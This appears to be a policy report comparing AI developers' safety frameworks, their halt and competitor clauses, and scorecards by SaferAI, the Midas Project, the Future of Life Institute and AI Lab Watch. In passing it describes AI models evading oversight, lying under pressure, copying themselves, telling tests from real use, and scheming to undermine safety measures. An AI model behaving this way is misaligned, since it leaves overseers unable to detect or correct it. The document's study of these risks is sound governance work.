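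**xAI** sets numerical thresholds. It worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to build a set of harmless and restricted biology and chemistry questions, and it accepts a model for deployment if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. For loss of control, it requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

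These are the easiest thresholds to check, and they measure the model with its safeguards on, so they come close to measuring the residual risk that paragraph IV covers. But a model that lies under pressure 49 percent of the time would pass. If each attempt at a restricted question had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and a model might always refuse the worst questions, but the limit doesn't require it to. Outsiders also can't repeat the biology test, because the questions are internal. xAI set no number for cyberattacks and relied on its basic refusal policy, because outside tests had put its models below a human professional.

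**Cohere** leaves out weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but covers risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and insecure code. METR attributes this to Cohere's focus on risks to its enterprise users. These are sensible priorities for a company that sells to businesses, which are more likely to be harmed by insecure code than by a pathogen. But Cohere signed a commitment about severe risks, which can also harm people with no connection to its customers. If Cohere thinks its models are too weak to pose such risks, it could have set a threshold and reported that they were far below it.

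Even the fuller frameworks cover the ministers' two examples from Seoul unevenly. All nine frameworks that METR credits with a threshold have one for help with chemical or biological weapons, if xAI's limit on answers counts. Most have none for evading human oversight. OpenAI treats the undermining of safeguards as a subject for research, and Google DeepMind calls its own levels for evading oversight "illustrative only" and attaches no criteria for acceptable risk. Magic does have a threshold for a model that could keep itself running and copy itself, and xAI has its dishonesty score. Google DeepMind's caution may be honest, given how new the science is, but its framework wouldn't oblige the company to stop anything after finding that a model could evade oversight.

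### When a company has to stop

The halt clauses differ in what triggers them and how much they stop. The table's entries for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are based on the companies' own documents, and those for the other seven companies are based on passages that METR quotes.

| Company | Trigger | What stops | Who decides | What lets work resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model needs stronger safeguards that the company can't put in place at once | Training of equally capable or stronger models, if security is the gap; deployment, if interim measures also fail | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Meeting the security standard (training) or the deployment standard (release) |
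| OpenAI | High capability without sufficient safeguards; Critical capability | External deployment at High; further development at Critical | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse | Sufficient safeguards; at Critical, a specified standard as well |
| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case or adequate security | External deployment; by implication, development if security is inadequate | An unnamed "governance function" | An adequate safety case; adequate security |
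| Meta | Significant help towards a threat scenario (High); uniquely enabling one (Critical) | Release at High; development at Critical | A leadership team approves releases | Risk reduced to moderate (High); adequate mitigations (Critical) |
| Microsoft | A risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and deployment | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | Mitigation practices that meet the risk |
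| Amazon | A critical capability that safeguards fail to contain | Deployment | Senior leadership | Appropriate additional safeguards |
| G42 | A required level of mitigation that it cannot achieve | Deployment is "restricted"; development pauses if security is the gap | Frontier AI Governance Board | Not stated |
| NVIDIA | "When necessary" | Development | Risk teams with power to intervene | Not stated |
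| Magic | A coding score passed before danger tests are ready; a "red line" crossed | Development | Not stated; engineers report to leadership and the board | Tests ready; danger mitigated or contained |
| xAI | A score at or above its limits | Deployment | Not stated; xAI designates "risk owners" | By implication, a score below the limit |

Anthropic's framework has the most detailed clause on halting. If a model needs the next level of safeguards, ASL-3, before they are ready, the company may first use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights on an isolated network. If those don't work, Anthropic says it will withdraw the model from use or, where security is the problem, delete the weights. It says this "should rarely be necessary". It also says it will pause training of any comparable or stronger model until its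 security meets the standard.

Under its framework, Anthropic can continue training a model if its security is good enough, even if its safeguards against misuse aren't ready. Google DeepMind likewise requires deployment safeguards only for deployment. Securing the weights and delaying release address the risk of misuse by outsiders, as in METR's biological example from 2023, but not the risk that a model is dangerous to the company running it.

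The frameworks partly settle whether internal use counts as deployment. OpenAI's biological safeguards at the High threshold apply before external deployment, so they would let Alder's engineers keep using a model after its release was cancelled. Its cybersecurity safeguards wouldn't automatically allow this, because they include protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction and reviews large internal deployments of models that can speed up AI research. Anthropic's deployment standards cover its employees as well as its customers.

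Amazon and xAI have no clause for stopping development. Amazon could withhold a dangerous model and still train a stronger one without violating the clauses METR quotes, though it also promises security measures once a model crosses a threshold. By METR's count, Magic has a clause for stopping development but none for stopping deployment. Its development clause takes effect unusually early. Once its models pass 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, Magic must have a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities before substantial further development, and it must halt development if the tests aren't ready by then.

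### "Will stop" and "may"

Some companies use firm language. Meta says it "will stop development", Microsoft "will pause development and deployment", and Amazon "will not deploy the model" until it has added safeguards. Others give themselves more discretion. Naver writes that it "should only deploy" systems whose safeguards have proven effective. xAI describes thresholds that it "may utilize". It also says it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if running it would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe, which, read literally, allows xAI to leave the system on even after reaching that conclusion.

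However firm its verb, a clause binds a company only if it has a trigger that others can recognise and a stated consequence. Microsoft's clause is worded as firmly as any, but it applies to "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate", and Microsoft decides what is sufficient. xAI's deployment limits have an exact trigger but no stated consequence if a model fails. Amazon, Meta and Anthropic come closest to having both, though even their triggers contain vague words such as "appropriately", "significant" and "adequately".

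Google DeepMind never explicitly says that it will halt. It introduces its conditions for deeming a risk acceptable with "if, for example", so a model could fail every listed condition and still qualify on other grounds. It is stricter about external deployment, which it says takes place "only after" the governance function finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured, checkable argument that the risk has been reduced to an appropriate level.

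In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions OpenAI's framework requires, encourages, allows, discourages or prohibits, and reached the conclusion in their title. That seems slightly harsh as a description of the wording, since OpenAI says plainly that it does not deploy models with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. But it seems a fair description of the effect, because the person who decides what counts as sufficient may also accept whatever risk remains, and no finding by the safety committee can prevent a release.

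Most of the clauses in the table have the same weakness. They leave the decision mainly to executives of the company that would lose money from a halt. Boards have some role at Anthropic, OpenAI and Magic, but Anthropic only has to inform its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead with a model. None of the ten clauses gives an outsider a veto, and the Seoul text doesn't require one.

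### When a rival goes first

Several companies' frameworks allow them to judge or relax their safeguards based on what other developers have done, although the Seoul commitments contain no such exception. These competitor clauses work in three different ways.

OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves to lower their requirements in response to other developers' actions. OpenAI may do so if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic says in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer has passed, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent measures and so poses a serious risk to the world.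 It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk, including its own contribution, and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's version is looser because it can take effect before the rival has reached the threshold and doesn't require Anthropic to stay safer than the rival. But Anthropic must admit how dangerous the situation is and ask for regulation, which OpenAI doesn't have to do. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors.

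Google DeepMind makes the comparison part of its ordinary assessment. When it decides whether a model is safe to release, it considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. If they are similarly capable and have few mitigations, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. It may also find its security adequate because it matches that of comparable models. Google DeepMind doesn't have to announce that it has relied on such a comparison or show that anything unusual has happened. In a milder version of this practice, OpenAI's safety committee weighs the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it assesses safeguards, and OpenAI has to tell the public only when it formally changes its requirements.

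Meta's Critical threshold includes a comparison with other developers' models. Meta's model must "uniquely" enable a threat scenario to reach that level, so it arguably doesn't qualify if someone else's model already makes the scenario possible. Meta would then have no duty to stop, and wouldn't need to relax any safeguard to continue.

The argument for these clauses is based on marginal risk, which is how much one more model adds to the existing danger. A terrorist will use whichever model is easiest to misuse. If a capable model is freely available without safeguards, a second company that withholds its own protects hardly anyone. The second company also loses revenue, staff and influence, perhaps to the developer that took less care. Google DeepMind argues that some mitigations would protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopted them. It recommends its highest level of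 security for models that could fully automate AI research, but says the whole field must adopt it.

That argument is strongest for misuse, where attackers can choose between models. It is weaker for loss of control, because each model that escapes oversight adds a danger of its own, whatever other models do. Google DeepMind's text partly reflects this difference. It lists other companies' models as a factor in assessing safeguards against misuse, but not in assessing the deployment safeguards on models that can speed up AI research.

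The main objection is that all developers' standards can fall toward those of the least careful one. Suppose three developers' safeguards block 99, 95 and 60 percent of dangerous requests. Once the third releases its model, the first could drop to 61 percent, letting through 39 dangerous requests in every hundred instead of one, and still be "more protective" than the third. If attackers could already use the third model, the first developer might sincerely conclude that it had added little to the overall risk, and the second could then reason in the same way.

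The third developer might later repair its safeguards and block 95 percent. The other two would then be the weakest, and attackers would move to them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says it must restore its old requirements once the rival has improved. OpenAI's clause is better than Google DeepMind's on this point, because its public notice would at least let outsiders see the first step down and argue about it, while Google DeepMind's routine comparison gives outsiders nothing to see.

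A company also needs to know how capable its rival's model is and how well that model is protected, but rivals don't publish everything. It has to make this judgement when it would lose the most by holding back. When OpenAI announced the clause, it said it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, but it would still be the only judge of that. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework had singled out the clause.

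Whether such a clause breaks the Seoul commitments depends on where in its framework the company puts it. Companies may define their thresholds by estimates of risk, so Meta can argue that it promised to stop only if its own model made a catastrophe newly possible. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to defend such a clause, because their thresholds are fixed capabilities and a rival's release doesn't make their own models less capable. If one of them lowered its safeguards for a model that had already crossed a threshold, it would have to show that the residual risk was still acceptable by the standard it had set beforehand, which it couldn't do just by pointing to a more dangerous competitor.

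## SaferAI's scoring of twelve frameworks

METR recorded whether each framework contained a given element, while SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, graded how complete twelve companies' frameworks were. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave Anthropic the highest score, only 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

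The scores measure how close each framework comes to an ideal that SaferAI took largely from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it kept a third of its Seoul commitments. Some of SaferAI's criteria closely match the Seoul text, but others, such as whistleblower protection, cover things the signatories never promised.

### How SaferAI graded the texts

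SaferAI's earlier system for rating AI developers, described in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, gave grades out of five, and every company scored far below the "strong" level, which started above four. In that first round, SaferAI looked at everything the companies had published, including model cards and research papers. It then moved to a scale from 0 to 100% and released new ratings in July 2025, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. The full study followed in December, and its authors have since revised it.

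The newer ratings cover only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues left out other documents because counting them would favour large companies, which publish more. Their other reason is that a framework is a standing commitment, while a model card describes what a company did on one occasion.

The study has 65 criteria in four parts, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification** covers how a company lists known dangers, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
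- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company will accept, and the thresholds it sets for its models and safeguards.
- **Risk treatment** covers the safeguards themselves and the checks on whether they still work.
- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It got 0% if its framework didn't mention the subject, 25% if the details were sparse, 50% if the information was adequate but had important gaps, and 100% if the framework matched the best practice anyone could expect. SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria and published its reasoning for all 780 judgements, with quotations and suggestions for improvement, so anyone who disagrees with a mark can check it.

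One researcher graded the first three parts and another graded governance. Two colleagues then reviewed the marks, and the group revised them until little disagreement remained. Reviewers who see a mark before forming an opinion will probably agree with it more often than people grading from scratch, so the group's agreement is fairly weak evidence that others would have given the same marks.

### The results

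The table's last column covers a single criterion from risk analysis and evaluation: whether the company has a policy to halt if it can't make its safeguards good enough.

| Company | Total | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Halt policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 50% |
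| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
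| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 0% |

Each total is the unweighted average of the four parts. For Anthropic, (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25, which rounds to 34%.

Anthropic leads because of its governance score. It has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a Long-Term Benefit Trust outside the board, and a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously. It also commits to an outside review about once a year, though the reviewers check only whether the company followed its procedures. If the score left out governance, OpenAI would lead with 33% to Anthropic's 29%, and G42 would drop from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Giving the four parts equal weight is reasonable, but someone who cared mostly about thresholds and safeguards would rank the companies differently.

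Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI and co-wrote the study, said when the ratings came out that Google DeepMind did some good research but made few solid commitments in its policies. The company's governance score of 12% fits his criticism, since its framework doesn't name the body that decides on releases.

The lowest scores need a different explanation. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise domain-specific risks instead of focusing only on catastrophic ones. SaferAI gave Cohere 75% for ranking risks by likelihood and severity, the highest of the twelve scores on that criterion. But Cohere excluded weapons of mass destruction and autonomous AI research as speculative, and Stelling and colleagues object that it didn't explain how it reached that decision or what would change it.

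### Tolerable risk

The Seoul signatories promised to say when a severe risk would become intolerable. SaferAI checked whether they had by looking for a "risk tolerance", the most risk a company will accept. Ideally the company would state it as a probability and a severity, for instance less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

No company did so, and all twelve scored below 25% on setting a tolerance. Meta scored highest, at 22%. It got 75% for describing its tolerance in words, because its framework names the catastrophes it wants to prevent. It got 10% for attaching probabilities to them and nothing for expressing the tolerance fully in numbers. Those three marks average about 28% and make up four-fifths of the score. The last fifth is for consulting the public or regulators about the tolerance and justifying any departure from other industries' norms.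 Meta got nothing for either, so its total was 0.8 × 28, or about 22%.

These weights make the result look slightly worse than it is, because a company that described its tolerance perfectly in words, but without numbers or consultation, would score only about 27%. The scores for the description in words are more useful for judging the Seoul commitments, since the signatories never promised to give probabilities. On that criterion OpenAI and xAI got 50%, and the other nine companies got 25% or less. Most of the frameworks therefore fall short of paragraph II even by this easier standard.

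Companies also scored low on thresholds. None got more than 50% for defining them in words or more than 25% for defining them in numbers, though the Seoul text calls for thresholds that can be assessed.

### Safeguards

SaferAI also looked for measurable targets for the safeguards a company needs once a model crosses a threshold. For example, a company might require a model to resist 99.9% of jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass its restrictions.

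For safeguards against misuse, Anthropic and OpenAI each got 10% for such targets, and the other ten companies got zero. For security against theft, Google DeepMind got 50%, Anthropic got 10%, and the other ten got zero.

xAI's zero seems too harsh. Its limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions is a measurable target for a safeguard. SaferAI's criterion requires a target for every threshold, and xAI has none for cyberattacks, so full marks would have been wrong. But on a scale where zero means that a framework doesn't mention the subject at all, xAI had earned something.

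The companies did worst on loss of control. SaferAI graded them on "assurance processes", ways to show that a model won't cause harm even if it is able to. The median score was 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, and xAI, Naver and Cohere scored 0%. Anthropic commits to developing an affirmative case that its models are safe but gives no road map for doing so, and Google DeepMind writes that it is researching approaches.

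Stelling and colleagues accept that this may reflect honest uncertainty, because nobody yet knows which measures would work. A company can't be blamed for failing to describe a method that doesn't exist. But it could include a halt clause that says at what capability level it would need the method and what it would do if the method weren't ready.

### Halting

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each scored 50% on their policy to halt, and no company scored higher. By SaferAI's definition, a score of 50% means important gaps remain.

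xAI's place in this group is odd at first sight, since METR found no condition for halting development in its framework. The two organisations were measuring different things. METR recorded development and deployment separately. SaferAI used one criterion for both, under which a company can get credit for pausing either, and also for having a process to withdraw a model already in use. xAI had written that it might shut a system down temporarily, which probably helped. A company can therefore get 50% from SaferAI and still have no rule against training a more dangerous model.

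METR and SaferAI disagreed in the other direction about Google DeepMind. METR credited its framework with conditions for halting both development and deployment, while SaferAI gave it 10%. The framework implies a halt but does not commit the company to one, and the two assessments differ mostly in how much credit they give for that implication. SaferAI's score seems a little low, given that Google DeepMind does make external deployment conditional on an adequate safety case.

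The halt policy also makes up only 3.25% of the total score. It is worth 20% of a subsection that is worth 65% of its part, and each part is worth a quarter of the whole (0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325). That is about twice the weight of an average criterion, but a perfect halt clause would still raise Meta's total by less than two points. The last column of the table, not the ranking, shows which companies promised most firmly to stop.

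### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score a company would get if it copied the best commitment on each criterion from any of the frameworks. This score, which they call the "peer ceiling", is 54%, three times the median.

The calculation is easiest to follow for decision-making, a subsection of governance with four equally weighted criteria:

| Criterion | Best mark | Who earned it | G42's mark |
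|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is responsible for each risk | 75% | Microsoft | 0% |
| A management committee handles risk | 90% | G42 | 90% |
| The company has rules for deciding whether to proceed | 75% | Six companies, including G42 | 75% |
| The company has a plan for incidents | 75% | NVIDIA | 50% |
| **Average** | **79%** | | **54%** |

G42 had the best score of any single company, 54%, but a company that borrowed from all of them would get 79%.

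SaferAI takes the ceiling as a sign that higher scores are feasible, because at least one company was willing to put each commitment in writing. This is good evidence against a company that calls a particular promise impossible. If OpenAI argued that nobody could commit to a fixed testing schedule, for example, Anthropic's framework would be a counterexample. Anthropic got 100% for its schedule, the only full mark among the 780 scores, while OpenAI got zero on the same criterion.

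The ceiling is weaker evidence that one company could keep all of these promises together. A written promise may never have affected a decision, and a measure that suits one company might not suit another. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the leading developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. It's easy for a company to promise to stop at a dangerous threshold if its models are years away from it, and Stelling and colleagues point out that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to carry out what they publish.

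This explains less than half of the gap. Repeating the calculation with only those five companies' published marks gives about 48%, which is lower than 54% but still well above Anthropic's 34%. Even the leading developers could therefore improve a lot by copying each other.

The room for improvement also varies by subject. In governance the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, while in risk analysis and evaluation the ceiling is only 39% and the median is 17%. SaferAI suggests that AI companies could improve their governance by adopting the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had. Risk analysis may need new methods, because nobody has developed good enough ones for frontier AI.

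That seems plausible, and it is bad news for the Seoul commitments in particular. The twelve frameworks reach at most 23% for setting a risk tolerance and 50% for the halt policy. None defines intolerable risk clearly enough, or commits to stopping firmly enough, for another company to copy.

### Is the standard fair?

SaferAI set a deliberately high standard. Airlines and nuclear operators can estimate the probability of an accident partly because they have decades of records. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and their tests are becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before deployment. A company's estimate that its next model had a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe might therefore be little better than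 a guess.

Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They defend the standard by arguing that a company always accepts some level of risk. If it doesn't state that level, it sets it implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't see when it accepts more. This is a strong argument for stating a tolerance but a weaker one for stating it in numbers, and Meta's 75% suggests that companies could do much better using only words.

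SaferAI also marked companies down for discretionary wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Companies have a reasonable case for such wording. Holden Karnofsky, defending Anthropic's decision to move away from a unilateral promise to pause, argued that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

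The authors say the answer depends on what a framework is for. Flexibility may be appropriate if companies use frameworks mainly to develop their own methods, but if outsiders are supposed to hold companies to them, a statement that a company "may" pause gives them nothing to enforce. The Seoul signatories made accountability one of their three outcomes, so it seems fair to judge their frameworks by the stricter standard. The Seoul text itself uses "as appropriate" several times, but not in the promise to halt.

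### What the scores leave out

Companies got no credit for good practices they hadn't written into their frameworks. Amazon might have an excellent internal audit team for AI risk, but SaferAI would still give it zero for internal audit because its framework doesn't mention one. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to keep non-sensitive plans private, and that a practice missing from a framework may also be missing at the company. The Seoul signatories also have less excuse for omissions than other companies, because they promised to be transparent about how they carry out their commitments.

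The opposite problem, that a company can get full marks for a promise it never keeps, is more serious. Publishing scores could encourage companies to improve their documents without changing what they do. SaferAI acknowledges this danger and mentions that xAI released Grok 4 without the test results it had promised.

The marks also reflect whether a framework includes a commitment more than whether that commitment would work. Naver got 90% for how often it evaluates its systems, although it has no capability threshold to compare the results with.

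### How much the graders could have changed the result

SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which then came third. This is a conflict of interest, particularly because SaferAI also designed the ideal on which it based the criteria. G42 got 90% for its risk committee and 90% for external audits, the highest of the twelve on both. It may well deserve these marks, since its framework names the committee's members and commits to an audit every year. But other organisations would be better placed to judge whether G42 outperforms Meta and Google DeepMind.

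Leaving out G42 barely changes the wider findings. The median of the remaining eleven companies is still 18%, and the peer ceiling falls by less than two points.

An earlier version of the study, which used the same 65 criteria, gives a rough idea of how stable the marks are. It gave Meta 75% for its halt policy and OpenAI 25%, while the revised version gives both 50%. The study reports that only xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during the analysis. The revised text still praises Meta as the only company with both a clear commitment to halt development and a clear process for deciding when to do so, which is hard to reconcile with giving OpenAI and xAI the same mark.

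A single mark can therefore easily be off by one step, which is 25 points in the middle of the scale. The totals vary much less because errors on 65 criteria tend to cancel out, and no company's total moved by more than one point between the two versions. The difference between Anthropic's 34% and OpenAI's 33% is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between either of them and Cohere would remain after almost any regrading.

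### Later changes to the frameworks

The revised study mentions the third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, but scores version 2.2. Anthropic's marks therefore include credit for a promise to pause that the company has since dropped.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions, gaps SaferAI had also reported. The agreement is reassuring, but the two assessments are not fully independent because the institute had used SaferAI's ratings in earlier work on its index.

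SaferAI's marks for halting are probably the most out of date. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers said in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause. Three of those four had tied for SaferAI's highest mark for halting. If SaferAI cut Anthropic's halting mark from 50% to zero and changed nothing else, the company's total would fall only from 34% to 33%.

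## Other report cards and why their rankings differ

SaferAI compared the frameworks with an ideal taken from other industries. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, instead graded companies on what they had promised in Seoul. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker appeared at the February 2025 deadline and covered the sixteen original signatories. The Midas Project (2025) gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and six companies an F. It found that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. On its website, it refers to "five key components", which are probably paragraphs I to V of the Seoul text.

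METR credits the same number of original signatories, ten, with a framework, so the two counts are easy to confuse. The UN agency ITU breaks down the tracker's results more clearly: six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The last six are probably IBM, Samsung, Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, the companies without a framework for severe risks. If so, Meta and xAI were among the four that had partly complied.

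METR later found six frameworks with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment. These can't all belong to the Midas Project's six companies, because METR's list includes Meta. Meta's framework may lack a component that METR didn't look for, or the Midas Project may have read the same clauses more strictly.

Even the six companies that had every component got no more than a B-. The Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but it credited companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with covering biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously or deceive their developers. The count of six measures whether companies included the required parts, while the letter grades also reflect how good those parts were.

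The tracker's author asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and called them "one opinionated take on the quality of the commitments as written". The grades also took account of how companies had carried out their commitments, where there was evidence. That is sensible, but companies with little public record could avoid being judged on this, while those with a long one could not.

The Midas Project relies on public donations, and most of its campaigners are unpaid volunteers. It refuses money from companies in the industries it monitors and from their leaders. It also campaigns against companies it thinks have broken their word, so it isn't a neutral examiner. The tracker's author planned to keep it up to date, but the group's website still describes a pledge by sixteen companies. The group did not grade the four later signatories in February 2025.

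### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. The fourth edition, Summer 2026, was still the latest one the institute listed in early December 2026. It covers nine companies, all of them Seoul signatories except Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The index is much broader than the Seoul commitments. Only four of its 37 indicators concern safety frameworks, and the rest cover subjects such as testing, present-day harms, whistleblowing and openness. Seven outside volunteer experts read the evidence and graded each company in six domains. The Future of Life Institute then averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

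| Signatory | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
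| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The safety frameworks column is the closest to the Seoul promise, but it doesn't measure quite the same thing. Zhipu got a D- there without having published a framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, its rating largely reflects Chinese regulation. Regulation doesn't fulfil Zhipu's promise to publish its own framework, though counting it may be a fair way to judge how safe a company is.

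Other domains include things the companies didn't promise in Seoul. For example, the reviewers treated work for armed forces as an emerging present-day harm and criticised Anthropic's military engagements. They also praised Google DeepMind's watermarks, which help people recognise AI-generated content. A company's overall grade can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to its framework.

The letter grades also make some small differences look large. A C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- is worth 2.7, and the institute evidently rounds down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. OpenAI's fall from a C+ in the previous edition to a C may mean very little. If all seven experts graded all six domains and the domains counted equally, one expert raising one of OpenAI's grades by a full letter would add 1 ÷ 42, or about 0.024 points, which is about enough to restore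 the C+. The gap of 0.69 points between Google DeepMind and Meta is much too large for one expert's change of mind to close.

Nobody outside the institute can repeat the calculation, because each expert decides how much weight to give the indicators and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Confidentiality protects the experts from pressure, but it also hides how much they disagreed. Seven Cs, for example, produce the same average as three As, three Fs and a C.

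A company might also object that some of its graders had taken sides. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, has called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The institute itself is an advocacy group, and its president, Max Tegmark, partly blamed a lack of regulation for the industry's direction when the previous edition came out, as The American Bazaar reported. These views probably lower the grades more than they change the ranking, because someone who thinks the whole industry is reckless has no obvious reason to prefer Anthropic to Meta.

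### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who started it without funding or any affiliation. AI Lab Watch (2025) covers six Seoul signatories and one non-signatory, DeepSeek, which scored 1%. Its scores date from 13 July 2025, before xAI's final framework and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft |
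|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
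| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| **Weighted total** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** |

"Scheming" here means that a model pretends to share its developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman wants companies to prepare for this before their models are capable enough to succeed at it, particularly when their own staff use the models.

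The categories mainly grade what companies do, and none grades the framework as a document. Under risk assessment, for example, a company should test whether its models have dangerous capabilities and run experiments on how much they help people cause harm. A well-written promise to do this later earns little. The standards are also very high. On security, companies should be preparing to protect their weights and code from the most capable hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up research. The highest score in this category was 5%.

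Stein-Perlman chose the criteria, weights and scores, and describes the scores and weights as "largely judgment calls". Stein-Perlman's announcement of this version, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), describes the scorecard as mainly a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then had so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they were "much better than nothing".

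### Meta and Google DeepMind

The graders disagree most visibly about how Meta and Google DeepMind compare. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 21%. Both results can be right, because SaferAI assessed only the companies' frameworks, while AI Lab Watch looked mainly at what the companies had done.

Google DeepMind scored 16.4 points higher than Meta on AI Lab Watch, and about 7.6 of those points came from risk assessment. That category has a weight of 29, so Google DeepMind's score of 0.27 earned it 7.8 points, while Meta earned 0.3. Safety research accounts for another 3.9 points of the gap, and the other five categories together account for the rest.

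Google DeepMind's lead therefore comes mostly from categories other than published research. Meta depends on research much more, earning 3.9 of its 4.6 points there. If AI Lab Watch dropped that category and spread its weight over the others, Google DeepMind would fall to about 15% and Meta to about 1%. The largest difference is in testing that the public can see. AI Lab Watch uses public information, so a company that tested its models carefully but published nothing would also score badly.

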